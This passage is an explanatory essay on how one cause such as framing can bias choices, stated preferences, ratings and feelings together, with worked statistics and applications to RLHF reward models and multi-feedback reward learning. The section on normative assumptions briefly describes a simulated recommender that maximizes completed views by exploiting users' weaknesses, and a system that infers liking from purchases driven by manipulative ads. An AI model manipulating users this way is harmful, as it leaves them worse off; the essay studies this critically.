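# Distortions that bias every human preference signal at once

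## Preference signals and the causes they share

Nobody can inspect another person's values directly, so an economist studying savers, or a company training an AI system to be useful, has to infer them from what people choose, what they say they want, how they rate things and how they react emotionally. Each of these is a preference signal. Observers usually treat agreement among several signals as confirmation, which is sound only if the signals could have gone wrong separately. A misleading brochure can bias a person's choice, words, ratings and feelings in the same direction, and to an observer the result looks just like a value. This is a shared distortion, an error that one cause produces in several signals at once.

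### Four signals, one decision

Dana has started a new job and must choose between two savings plans. One puts her money into her employer's stock, and the other puts it into a diversified fund. Suppose that in this choice she cares about having enough to live on in old age.

The first signal is Dana's choice to sign up for the stock plan. Economists have traditionally given choices the most weight because choices have consequences that merely stating a preference does not. They call the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions "revealed preferences". *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes these from "normative preferences", which represent the person's actual interests. A choice should reveal what Dana will give up to get something else.

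Her stated preference is what she tells a colleague who asks which plan she wants. It should reveal her goals, including goals she fails to act on, and an interviewer can ask for it when she has no choice to make. Beshears and colleagues mention a diner who can say, four hours before dinner, how many courses she plans to eat. *How people know their risk preference* (2020) describes two separate traditions in research on risk taking. Economists mostly study choices, such as real savings behaviour or picks between lotteries, while psychologists more often ask people how willing they are to take risks.

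Dana also gives the stock plan nine out of ten and the fund five. A rating should show how strong her preference is, which a single choice between two plans does not. The last signal is her emotional reaction, which may be relief as she signs or perhaps regret a year later when she opens her statement. Feelings should show how well an outcome suits her without her having to compose an answer, and regret is one of the main ways people recognize that what they did differs from what they wanted.

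### Noise, signal-specific bias and shared distortion

A little notation helps to keep three kinds of error apart. Let v stand for how much better the stock plan really serves Dana's values than the fund does. If a secure old age is what she wants, v is probably negative, since a failing employer could take her job and her savings together. Signal number k then reads

sₖ = v + c + bₖ + eₖ.

The term eₖ is noise, error with no consistent direction. For example, Dana is in a hurry and circles nine when on another day she would have circled eight. If she is asked often enough, these errors average out. The term bₖ is signal-specific bias, a systematic error that affects only one signal. For example, Dana may be a generous rater who never goes below five. The term c is the shared distortion.

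Subtracting one signal from another gives (bⱼ − bₖ) + (eⱼ − eₖ), which contains neither v nor c. Comparing signals can therefore expose a bias in one of them, but it gives no information about c. Real distortions will rarely be the same size in every signal, so they may leave some trace in the differences. But if a distortion shifts every signal in the same direction, the signals can still agree on the wrong plan.

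Retirement saving supplies real cases of each pattern. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their savings plans. When employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after being hired. With automatic enrolment and a right to opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. Much of this looks like inertia, which acts on choices more than on words. At one company two-thirds of survey respondents thought their savings rate too low, and a third of those planned to raise it within two months, yet almost none did. Here the signals disagree, and the disagreement is what gives the bias away. (The same default could also produce a shared distortion. Some employees take it for a considered recommendation, and those employees may come to believe in the plan as well as stay in it.)

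Employer stock is the harder case, which is why Dana's example uses it. Workers buy a lot of it for their retirement accounts, and in surveys they rate it, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. The purchases and the survey answers agree because the same mistaken belief about risk lies behind both. Averaging over many workers does not help either. Beshears and colleagues point out that aggregate behaviour is informative when individual errors average out to roughly zero, and they judge that the errors behind employer stock holdings probably do not. They also note that, because workers cannot hold a negative amount of the stock, large errors with no overall bias would still make average holdings too high. That could explain the purchases, but it does not obviously explain the survey answers.

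### What a reward model does with these errors

AI developers rely on the same signals at a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, or sometimes score a single response. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model to predict human approval. They then adjust the AI system so that the reward model gives its responses high scores.

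The standard way to fit a reward model to comparisons, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response i a hidden score rᵢ and takes the probability that a judge prefers i to j to be

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

Training searches for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can identify only those differences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes.

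The formula accounts for noise, so an annotator who slightly favours i will sometimes pick j, but it has no term for a distortion that all annotators share. Suppose some feature of the display adds dᵢ to every annotator's impression of response i. The fitted score then tends towards rᵢ + dᵢ, and hiring more annotators only makes the estimate of that sum more precise.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, trace the difficulty to the procedure's implicit assumptions that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when annotators differ. They grant that these assumptions are plausible where one response is clearly better, but on value-laden questions people often form an opinion on the spot or answer without having one. In two datasets of human judgements, they found that annotators'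 inconsistency leaned systematically in one direction, and that dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. However, repeating a question to check for consistency will not catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", or one who is affected by the same distortion each time.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix values

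Observing more of what people do is not enough to identify their preferences, even if they choose rationally. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026) conclude from their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour and that singling one out takes strong prior assumptions about both rewards and beliefs. For example, someone who saves little may care little about the future and forecast her medical bills correctly, or she may care a great deal and underestimate the bills.

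Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of rationality, which makes the problem much worse. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, the decision procedure that turns R into a policy π. The policy specifies what the person does in every situation, and the planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

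One family of rival pairs comes from negating both the planner and R. For any planner p, define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). A rational agent who wants R therefore behaves identically in every situation to an anti-rational agent who wants the reverse and reliably picks the worst means to it. Dana's enrolment form fits three explanations. She might want security and be mistaken about stock, she might want to own a piece of her employer and be making no mistake, or she might want to be destitute in old age and reliably pick the worst means to it.

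Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd readings like the last one. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any compatible pair generates the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does. Under the second pair, Dana is perfectly rational and wanted exactly what she did, mistakes included. A sensible account of her has to include more information, such as how strong each of her biases is and in which circumstances. Simplicity also barely distinguishes (p, R) from (−p,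 −R), because the minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

The proofs about useless and reversed pairs hold for any reasonable programming language, though what counts as reasonable is an open question. The claim that the sensible pair is well above the minimum is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human biases are intricate and that people's judgements of rationality vary widely. The reversed pair is a serious problem even without this conjecture.

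A commenter named Veedrac objected that the result concerns abstract functions, and that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person competently seeking a good outcome from one incompetently seeking a bad one. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that having a preference is an interpretation observers adopt, not a fact about the world, which is part of a longer dispute over whether true preferences exist. The 2017 paper allows that examining the decision procedure might help. In its example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because his confidence suggests he has better cards. Her action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites. Reading Alice's program would show which she wants if the parts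 labelled "cards" and "behaviour" really did those jobs, but a human brain has no such labels.

### Normative assumptions

Inferring values from behaviour requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's real values that behaviour alone cannot supply. People use such premises constantly and mostly agree on them. For example, hearing a random high number makes buyers offer more for a product, but hardly anyone thinks it makes the product more valuable to them.

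In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong adds two versions of that experiment. In the second version the seller compliments or insults the buyer, and in the third the whole exchange is made public. A change in the offer would seem a plain bias in the original, something in between in the second version, and perfectly rational in the third. The shift in behaviour could be the same each time, but the observer would judge it differently because their view of what a person may reasonably care about differs between versions.

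Asking people what they value still requires such premises, because answers are behaviour too. People mislead and misjudge themselves, and if their statements are labelled true or false, the labels are also human answers. Armstrong's earlier post, *Normative assumptions: regret*, considers someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone and professes to be happy only with the sword. If expressed regret is accurate, the person prefers the sword. This assumption helps, but it doesn't rule out an anti-rational reading in which the person wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails to lie successfully. The assumption also fails in ordinary settings, such as when the giver is a beloved aunt standing in the room.

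*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) uses a simulated video recommender to illustrate the harm from getting the premises wrong. Whether a simulated user finishes a video depends equally on how well it fits the user's preferences and on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, fit the user's weaknesses. A system that used information about both to maximize completed views got about 77% of its videos watched to the end, but it left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. A system that picked what users would most prefer got about 46% of its videos watched to the end and scored +3. These figures depend on how the model weighs tricks against preferences, but anyone who took viewing as the measure of value would still rank the two systems in the wrong order.

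### Triangulation and its condition

If no single signal is good enough, one proposed remedy is to combine several. Epidemiologists, who often cannot run the experiments they want, call this triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from approaches whose key sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Two such approaches are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer, so their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. The evidence is stronger if their biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions.

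The argument depends entirely on the sources being unrelated, and using different methods does not guarantee that. Lawlor and colleagues discuss a drug trial and a genetic study that both estimate how cholesterol affects heart disease. The trial uses statins, while the genetic study uses variants that act on the same biological pathway as statins. The designs have little in common, but if statins also affect the heart by some route other than cholesterol, the variants probably do too, which would make both estimates wrong for the same reason.

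Dana's four signals can fail in the same way. If all four come after she has formed her belief about the stock, they all measure that belief. A question about outcomes instead of plans, such as how she would feel about losing her job and her savings in the same month, might avoid this problem.

Proposals to combine signals do not always account for shared causes of error. Beshears and colleagues suggest that governments advise savers only where many measures of their interests agree. These measures include the choices of experienced and educated savers, which should filter out some shared mistakes. In machine learning, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, in the hope that different kinds might correct one another's biases. They simulated all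 six kinds from known rewards and, to imitate human error, added random noise with no built-in direction. Their results are evidence about whether varied feedback can train a useful model and how noise affects it, but they do not show what happens when real people give all six kinds of feedback under the same misapprehension.

### Where the five causes act

Five causes of shared distortion act at different stages between a value and its signals. Framing acts first, on the description of the options from which Dana forms every later judgement. Limited attention affects what she takes in, so a fact she never notices, such as how often single companies fail, influences neither her choice nor her ratings. When she already wants one answer to be right, motivated reasoning leads her to weigh the evidence she has noticed in its favour. Social desirability acts mainly between her judgement and its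 expression, and it can affect what she does as well as what she says, since people also use their behaviour to make an impression. The learning system can influence any stage, and over time can change the value itself, because a system that learns from Dana's signals may also decide what she sees next. Armstrong and Mindermann give a mild example in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the products, and concludes that they really like them.

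## How much agreement proves when errors are shared

When Dana's choice, words, rating and feelings all favour the stock plan, an observer has four signals instead of one. The more error the four share, the less doubt the extra three remove. Even a modest amount of shared error removes most of the value the extra signals would have if their errors were independent, and sometimes further agreement should make the observer less confident.

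### What averaging leaves behind

Each signal is the sum of the value v, the shared distortion c, a signal-specific bias and noise. For the moment, let eₖ stand for the last two together, so that

sₖ = v + c + eₖ.

Assume that the eₖ are unrelated to one another and to c. The observer does not know c but may have some idea of how large such distortions tend to be. Let C be the variance of c and E the variance of each eₖ. The average of n signals is

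s̄ = v + c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

The sum of n unrelated errors has variance nE, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The average therefore misses v by an error with variance

C + E/n.

More signals shrink the second term and do nothing to the first. Suppose C is 0.5 and E is 1. One signal then has an error variance of 1.5, and the average of four has 0.75. Two signals with the same total error and nothing in common would also have reached 0.75, so these four are worth only two independent ones. The general formula for this effective number of signals is

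(C + E) / (C + E/n) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ = C/(C + E) is the fraction of one signal's error variance that all the signals share. Here ρ is one third. Ten signals are worth 2.5 independent ones, a hundred are worth about 2.9, and no number is worth more than three, because the ceiling is 1/ρ.

The ceiling compares many signals with one, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose careful interviewing cuts E from 1 to 0.1 and leaves C at 0.5. Every estimate becomes more accurate, but the ceiling drops to 1.2, so a second question is hardly worth asking.

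The kinds of extra signals an observer collects also matter. Let B be the variance of signal-specific bias, and let E now cover noise alone. If an observer collects k kinds of signal, m times each, their average has error variance C + B/k + E/(km). Repeating the same question reduces only the noise, while adding a new kind of signal also reduces the signal-specific bias, though neither reduces C. If C, B and E are all 0.5, four ratings from Dana leave an error variance of 1.125, and one signal from each of four kinds leaves 0.75.

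### Unanimity between two options

Now suppose that the observer only wants to know which of two plans, A or B, serves Dana better, and that each signal simply favours one or the other. Before seeing any signals, the observer thinks the two equally likely. Each signal is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, unless a common cause is at work. There is a 10% chance of such a cause, perhaps a slanted brochure, and it makes every signal favour A whatever the truth. The chance that all n signals favour A is then

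0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 if A is better, and

0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 if B is better.

With even prior odds, the probability that A is better is the first number divided by the sum of the two. For two signals, the numbers are 0.676 and 0.136, so the probability is 83%.

| Signals, all favouring A | Probability that A is better, if no common cause is possible | Probability that A is better, with a 10% chance of a common cause | Probability that the common cause is at work |
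|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 18% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 25% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 84% | 30% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 82% | 35% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 66% | 67% |

Confidence that A is better peaks at three unanimous signals. If B is better, unanimous support for A soon has only one likely explanation, the common cause, which keeps the chance of such agreement from falling below 0.1. That chance drops only from 0.107 with three signals to 0.101 with four. If A is better, the chance of unanimous support drops more, from 0.561 to 0.469, because undistorted signals are wrong a fifth of the time and a long run of correct ones is rare. Beyond three signals, the ratio between the two chances shrinks as more signals agree, and the probability that A is better falls back toward 50%, where it started.

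Averaging never made the estimate worse because the observer already knew the size of the shared error. Here the observer doesn't know whether the signals share a source of error, and agreement between them is evidence that they do.

A dissenting signal can therefore strengthen the case for A. The probability of A is 94% when three signals favour A and one favours B, but only 82% when all four favour A, because a single signal for B rules out a cause that makes every signal favour A. The gap shrinks if the cause makes each signal favour A only 90% of the time. Three out of four then gives 88%, and four out of four gives 87%.

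Confidence also eventually falls as signals are added under other assumptions. With a 1% chance of a common cause, confidence peaks at 97% with four signals and falls to 92% with ten. If the chance is 10% but the cause is equally likely to push towards A or B, confidence is 90% with three signals and 75% with ten.

### Witnesses and judges

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same effect in police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. Its error rates come from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime. Witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time when he was in the line, and 80% of them picked somebody when he was absent. If those witnesses pick at random from a line of six, an innocent suspect has a 13.3% chance of being identified. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that a few parades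 are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous or the staff steer witnesses towards him, and that each witness in a biased parade identifies the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

If 1% of police identity parades are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness testifies, the probability of guilt peaks when three witnesses unanimously identify the suspect, and it never reaches 95%. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that bias rates below 1% are too optimistic for real parades.

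They also apply the model to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges condemned him. Using modern estimates of how often juries err, they find that requiring at least one dissenter would have made wrongful convictions substantially rarer. They warn that their exact curve is probably wrong, partly because judges talk to one another.

The model treats bias as all or nothing, and the results would change if bias came in degrees or if distorted evidence still tracked the truth a little. In the second case, Gunn and colleagues explain, confidence falls as the observer comes to suspect the distortion, then climbs back towards certainty as the weak evidence accumulates. An example would be a brochure that sways nearly everyone but is slightly more likely to sway people whom employer stock really suits. However, the recovery takes far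 more signals than the four Dana supplies.

The last example from Gunn and colleagues is closer to the averaging case. A computer can check whether a number is prime by repeating a randomized test. Each round wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so after 64 rounds the risk should be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of that over a month at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and more rounds can't bring the risk below that figure.

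### When a second source adds something

Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of the problem under the name of the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence does. Triangulation relies on something like it. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that the thesis can fail. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or worthless, and the observer does not know which. A worthless source answers at random and gives a positive report with probability a. They compare two positive reports from one source with two positive reports from separate, independent sources, and find that the single source confirms more whenever

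(1 − a)(1 − r) > ½.

For example, let r and a both be 0.2 and let the hypothesis start at even odds. One positive report raises its probability to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 84% if it comes from an independent source, but to 88% if it comes from the same source. A worthless source would probably have contradicted its first report, so a source's consistency suggests that it is reliable.

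Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom give random results. An economist who computes the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer, whether or not the correlation reflects a cause. Claveau also discusses OPERA, an experiment that appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown systematic error, and an identical second run would not have persuaded them, since the error would have recurred. A second experiment, ICARUS, was more useful because it had its own detector, though it was only partly independent because it shared OPERA's neutrino beam.

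In Claveau's version of the model, a worthless source either always gives a positive report or always gives a negative one. With the same numbers as before, a second positive report from the same source leaves the probability at 69%. A second independent source still raises it to 84%, and full independence now gives a higher probability than full dependence for every setting of the model.

The two models fit different faults in preference signals. An annotator who clicks at random is a randomizing source, and asking the same question twice will tend to reveal that. A saver who has misunderstood the risk of employer stock behaves like Claveau's stuck source, so her consistency doesn't make her answers more credible.

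Most real signals are only partly independent, and the results for such cases are less settled. Claveau found that making sources slightly more independent can weaken confirmation, but only when each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these exceptions disappear under a better one. The exceptions in Bovens and Hartmann's model remain.

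In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier describe an exception that holds however partial independence is measured and does not require a poor source. In Dana's case, the hypothesis is that she really wants to own part of her employer. Two facts would support it, such as that she once took shares in place of a bonus and that she turned down a better-paid job elsewhere. Each has a 33% chance of being true if the hypothesis is right and a 1% chance if it is wrong. The only source for both is one interview, which has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of leading her to say yes to everything. The hypothesis starts at 50%. It rises to 79% when she confirms the first fact, then falls to 67% when she confirms the second, because two rare facts are harder to believe than an interview that invites agreement. Asking about the first fact again, instead of the second,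 would have left the figure at 79%.

Asking different questions therefore does not protect an observer from shared errors if all the answers come through one channel. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb", but it holds without exception when they compare two fully independent sources with a single shared one, whether the reports concern the same fact or different facts.

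### Why correlations cannot find the shared error

All these calculations need a figure for how much error the signals share, and an analyst might hope to estimate it from the signals themselves. Suppose Dana's employer collects all four signals from a thousand employees. Let V be the variance of v across employees, let C now be the variance of c across them, and suppose that v and c are unrelated. Any two different signals then have covariance

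Cov(sⱼ, sₖ) = V + C,

while each signal on its own has variance V + C + E. The analyst can work out E and the sum V + C, but has no way of dividing the sum. If V is 1, C is 0.5 and E is 1, every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.6. If V is 0 and C is 1.5, every pair again has a correlation of 0.6, although now the employees all have the same values and differ only in how badly something has misled them. A fifth signal would supply more covariances, each equal to the same sum.

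A distortion can also leave the correlations unchanged. If a brochure misleads every employee by the same amount, c does not vary between them and C is zero. The correlations then reflect only real differences in values, even though every signal from every employee is wrong.

An uneven distortion is easier to detect. If it moves ratings twice as far as choices, covariances will differ from pair to pair, and a two-factor model may fit the data better than a one-factor model. But a good fit does not show which factor is the value, or whether either is. An analyst who knew the two-to-one ratio could remove the distortion by subtracting the rating from twice the choice signal, which leaves v plus noise. Finding the ratio requires a study that changes the suspected cause without changing the value.

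### What economists' agreement tests check

Economists have a formal test of whether several sources of evidence agree, and it has the same blind spot. Suppose an economist wants to estimate β, the effect of a year of schooling on earnings. Comparing people with more and less schooling is misleading, because ability affects both schooling and pay. Economists therefore look for an instrument, a variable that affects schooling and has no other connection with earnings. Distance from the nearest college might be one. In a large sample, the estimate based on an instrument z approaches

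β + Cov(z, u) / Cov(z, x),

where x is schooling and u is everything else that affects earnings. A valid instrument is unrelated to u, so the second term is zero.

An economist with two instruments can estimate the same β twice and use a test of overidentifying restrictions to check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would allow. A single instrument allows no such check. Suppose a year of schooling really raises earnings by 6%, and the instruments are distance from the nearest two-year college and distance from the nearest four-year college. If ambitious families live near both, each instrument might overstate the effect by four percentage points. Both estimates would then be near 10%, and the test detects no problem. If only one instrument had this fault, the estimates would be near 6% and 10%, and the test might well reject the pair, even though one estimate is correct.

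*A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions* (Parente and Santos Silva, 2012) therefore argues that these tests reveal little about whether the conditions implied by the economic model are valid. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) describes when the test is inconsistent, meaning that it can miss a violation even with unlimited data. The simplest case is when the instruments' errors match, as in the schooling example. Even when the errors differ, the test can miss serious ones in samples of ordinary size.

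The test checks for coherence, as does comparing Dana's choice with her rating. If her choice and rating agree, they probably have about the same error, which may or may not be zero.

### Learning one reward from several kinds of feedback

Machine learning researchers have begun to combine different kinds of human feedback in a single estimate, so the independence of errors has become a practical question for them too. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer one hidden reward function R from four kinds of feedback, each with its own formula for how a person with reward R would respond:

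- Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- In demonstrations, the person is more likely to take an action the more reward it leads to in the long run.
- For ratings, the person has a noisy impression of quality and sorts it into grades using cut-off points.
- Stops record when a supervisor halts the system, which becomes more likely the further its actions have fallen short of the best available.

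Baur and colleagues then multiply the formulas together:

p(R | all feedback) ∝ p(R) × p(comparisons | R) × p(demonstrations | R) × p(ratings | R) × p(stops | R).

The method has an advantage over training a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaging the results, which is close to what Metz and colleagues did with their six kinds. Separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales, and averaging mixes those scales. Baur and colleagues found that joint inference did better than averaging in every environment where they compared the two.

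Multiplying the formulas is valid only if the kinds of feedback are conditionally independent given the true reward R. This means that if you already knew R, learning that a person's ratings were too high would give you no reason to expect her comparisons to err in the same direction. Multiplying the formulas therefore assumes that the shared distortion c is zero.

If the assumption is false, the method converges on the wrong reward. Suppose a person's real reward is R, but a misunderstanding leads her to compare, demonstrate, rate and stop as if it were R + c. All four formulas then fit R + c well, so none of the feedback is evidence against it. As with a reward model trained on comparisons alone, more feedback only increases confidence in the wrong reward.

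With C at 0.5 and E at 1, as before, a learner that judges its error from the scatter among signals is overconfident, because c moves all the signals together and the scatter reflects only the noise. After four signals, it estimates the variance of its error as 0.25, when the true value is 0.75. After a hundred, it estimates 0.01, when the true value is 0.51. Baur and colleagues suggest using the inferred uncertainty to analyse the model's confidence and the consistency of different kinds of feedback. That may work well, but low uncertainty does not rule out a shared error.

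The experiments on corrupted feedback test errors in one kind of feedback at a time, not errors shared by every kind. They simulated all the feedback from known rewards, then made comparisons or demonstrations far noisier than the model assumed, added random noise to ratings, or made the supervisor much slower to stop the system than the model assumed. In two small grid worlds, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were bad. A model trained on the bad comparisons alone kept 79% in one world and 25% in the other. When the demonstrations were bad, the combined model kept only 38% and 50%.

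These results are encouraging for noise and for faults confined to one kind of feedback, since good feedback of other kinds made up for most of them. Baur and colleagues also spoiled all four kinds at once, which left 43% and 50% of performance. But each kind had its own separate fault, and nothing pushed all four towards the same false reward, so this did not test shared distortion. They acknowledge that real human feedback may have systematic biases and leave applying the method to it for future work.

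A developer could add a term for c to the model, which would at least correct the overconfidence. Suppose v varies between people with variance V and the observer measures signals from the average person's. The best estimate of one person's v is then

V / (V + C + E/n) × s̄.

With V at 1, C at 0.5 and E at 1, the observer should attribute 57% of what four signals agree on to the person's values. With unlimited signals, the share rises only to two thirds. The developer has to choose V and C before seeing any feedback, and can't detect a wrong choice from how much the signals agree.

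## Framing: when the presentation moves every signal

One way to look for a shared error is to change its suspected cause and see which signals move. Framing is the easiest of the five causes to test this way because it only requires rewriting the question. A frame is a feature of presentation that changes people's responses without changing the options. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give examples such as the choice of default, the order of the options and which of their features stand out.

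Frames can affect several signals because they act before people evaluate their options. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) divide a decision into two phases, in which people first form a picture of the options, the outcomes and their chances, and then evaluate that picture. Suppose Dana's brochure says that her employer's stock rose in seven of the past ten years. Another brochure could say, just as truthfully, that it fell in three of them. Whichever brochure she reads gives her the picture behind all four of her signals. She probably won't correct for this because, as Tversky and Kahneman note, people are normally unaware of other ways their decision could have been framed.

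### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students, 72%, chose the certain option. A second group of 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although it was the same programme the first group had been offered.

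Their explanation comes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that each additional unit counts for a little less. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives a standard version in which a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option is more attractive. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth about −439 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −418, so the gamble is more attractive. This calculation leaves out the full theory's adjustment of the probabilities.

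Later studies confirm the direction of the effect but suggest that it is usually smaller. In the original experiment, the share of people choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed. Kühberger reports a gap of 22 points across more than 40 similar studies, and about 26 points in a study that systematically varied the subject, the numbers and the wording. The effect also appeared in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

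Framing effects can persist when real money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman gave people two decisions about gambles to make together. When the payoffs were hypothetical, 73% chose a combination that was plainly worse than another on offer, and only 3% chose the better one. When another 86 people saw the outcomes already combined, all of them chose the better one. With real payoffs and smaller stakes, 60% of a new group still chose the worse combination when they saw the decisions separately. Comparing the two frames shows which one misled people here, but it doesn't in the disease problem, where Tversky and Kahneman say it is not obvious which preference a person should give up.

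Another objection to the disease problem is that its two descriptions are not quite equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since it doesn't mention the other 400. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the framing effect disappeared when participants were told both numbers, 200 saved and 400 dead. That could be because they saw both frames at once or because they didn't have to guess what happened to the other 400. If guessing is the reason, part of the reversal is a sensible response to an incomplete description.

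### Ratings and feelings

Choices alone cannot show that a frame moves the other signals, but a study by Kühberger and a colleague provides some evidence on ratings. People in the study evaluated each option separately instead of choosing between them. The frame changed their evaluation of the certain option but had little effect on their evaluation of the risky one. An observer who compared people's choices with their ratings would therefore find the same distortion in both.

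Neuroscientists have looked for an emotional reaction behind the choices. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* describes a task in which twenty people in a brain scanner received some money, then had four seconds to choose between a certain amount and a gamble of equal expected value. The certain amount was framed as either a gain or a loss. For example, out of £50 they could "keep £20" or "lose £30". They gambled on 43% of trials in the "keep" frame and 62% in the "lose" frame, and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was more active when they chose in line with the frame.

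That result suggested that emotion drives the effect, but later evidence has weakened the case. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested two patients with a rare disease that had caused both amygdalas to degenerate. The patients gambled more than other people overall, yet they showed the usual framing effect. Either the amygdala doesn't cause the effect, or these patients differ from people who simply lack an amygdala. Later scans of 143 people suggested instead that people follow the frame when they make less of an effort, because their brain activity during those choices looked more like activity at rest.

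Wine tasting provides more direct evidence about feelings. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), Antonio Rangel and colleagues told 20 people they were tasting five wines, priced from $5 to $90 a bottle. There were only three, and two of them appeared twice at different prices, including one presented at both $10 and $90. The tasters rated the same wine as more pleasant when they believed it cost more, and activity rose in a part of the brain that many neuroscientists think tracks pleasantness. In a later tasting without prices, according to Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, the same people liked the cheapest wine best.

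The tasters had seen the price before either measurement, so a false price could affect both the ratings and the scans, and the scans don't independently confirm the ratings. Rangel also cautioned that the team had hard evidence only about brain activity, and none that people really enjoyed the wine more. If they did, the label changed the experience itself, which makes the result harder to call an error.

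*How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017) repeated the 20-person experiment with 30 people and found the effect again. Identical wines received an average rating of 4.19 with a €3 label and 5.21 with an €18 label. In a blind tasting a week later, the average was 5.03, so the €3 label had lowered ratings much more than the €18 label had raised them. This replication makes the basic effect more credible, though the sample was still small and the team overlapped with the original one.

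Frames don't always move signals by the same amount. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 food studies in which favourable wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. An observer who compared the two would have noticed something wrong. Kühberger also reports that describing one attribute favourably, such as calling beef 80% lean instead of 20% fat, has less effect or none once people have tried the product. The danger is greatest when all the signals come from people who have only read a description, as Dana has.

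### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

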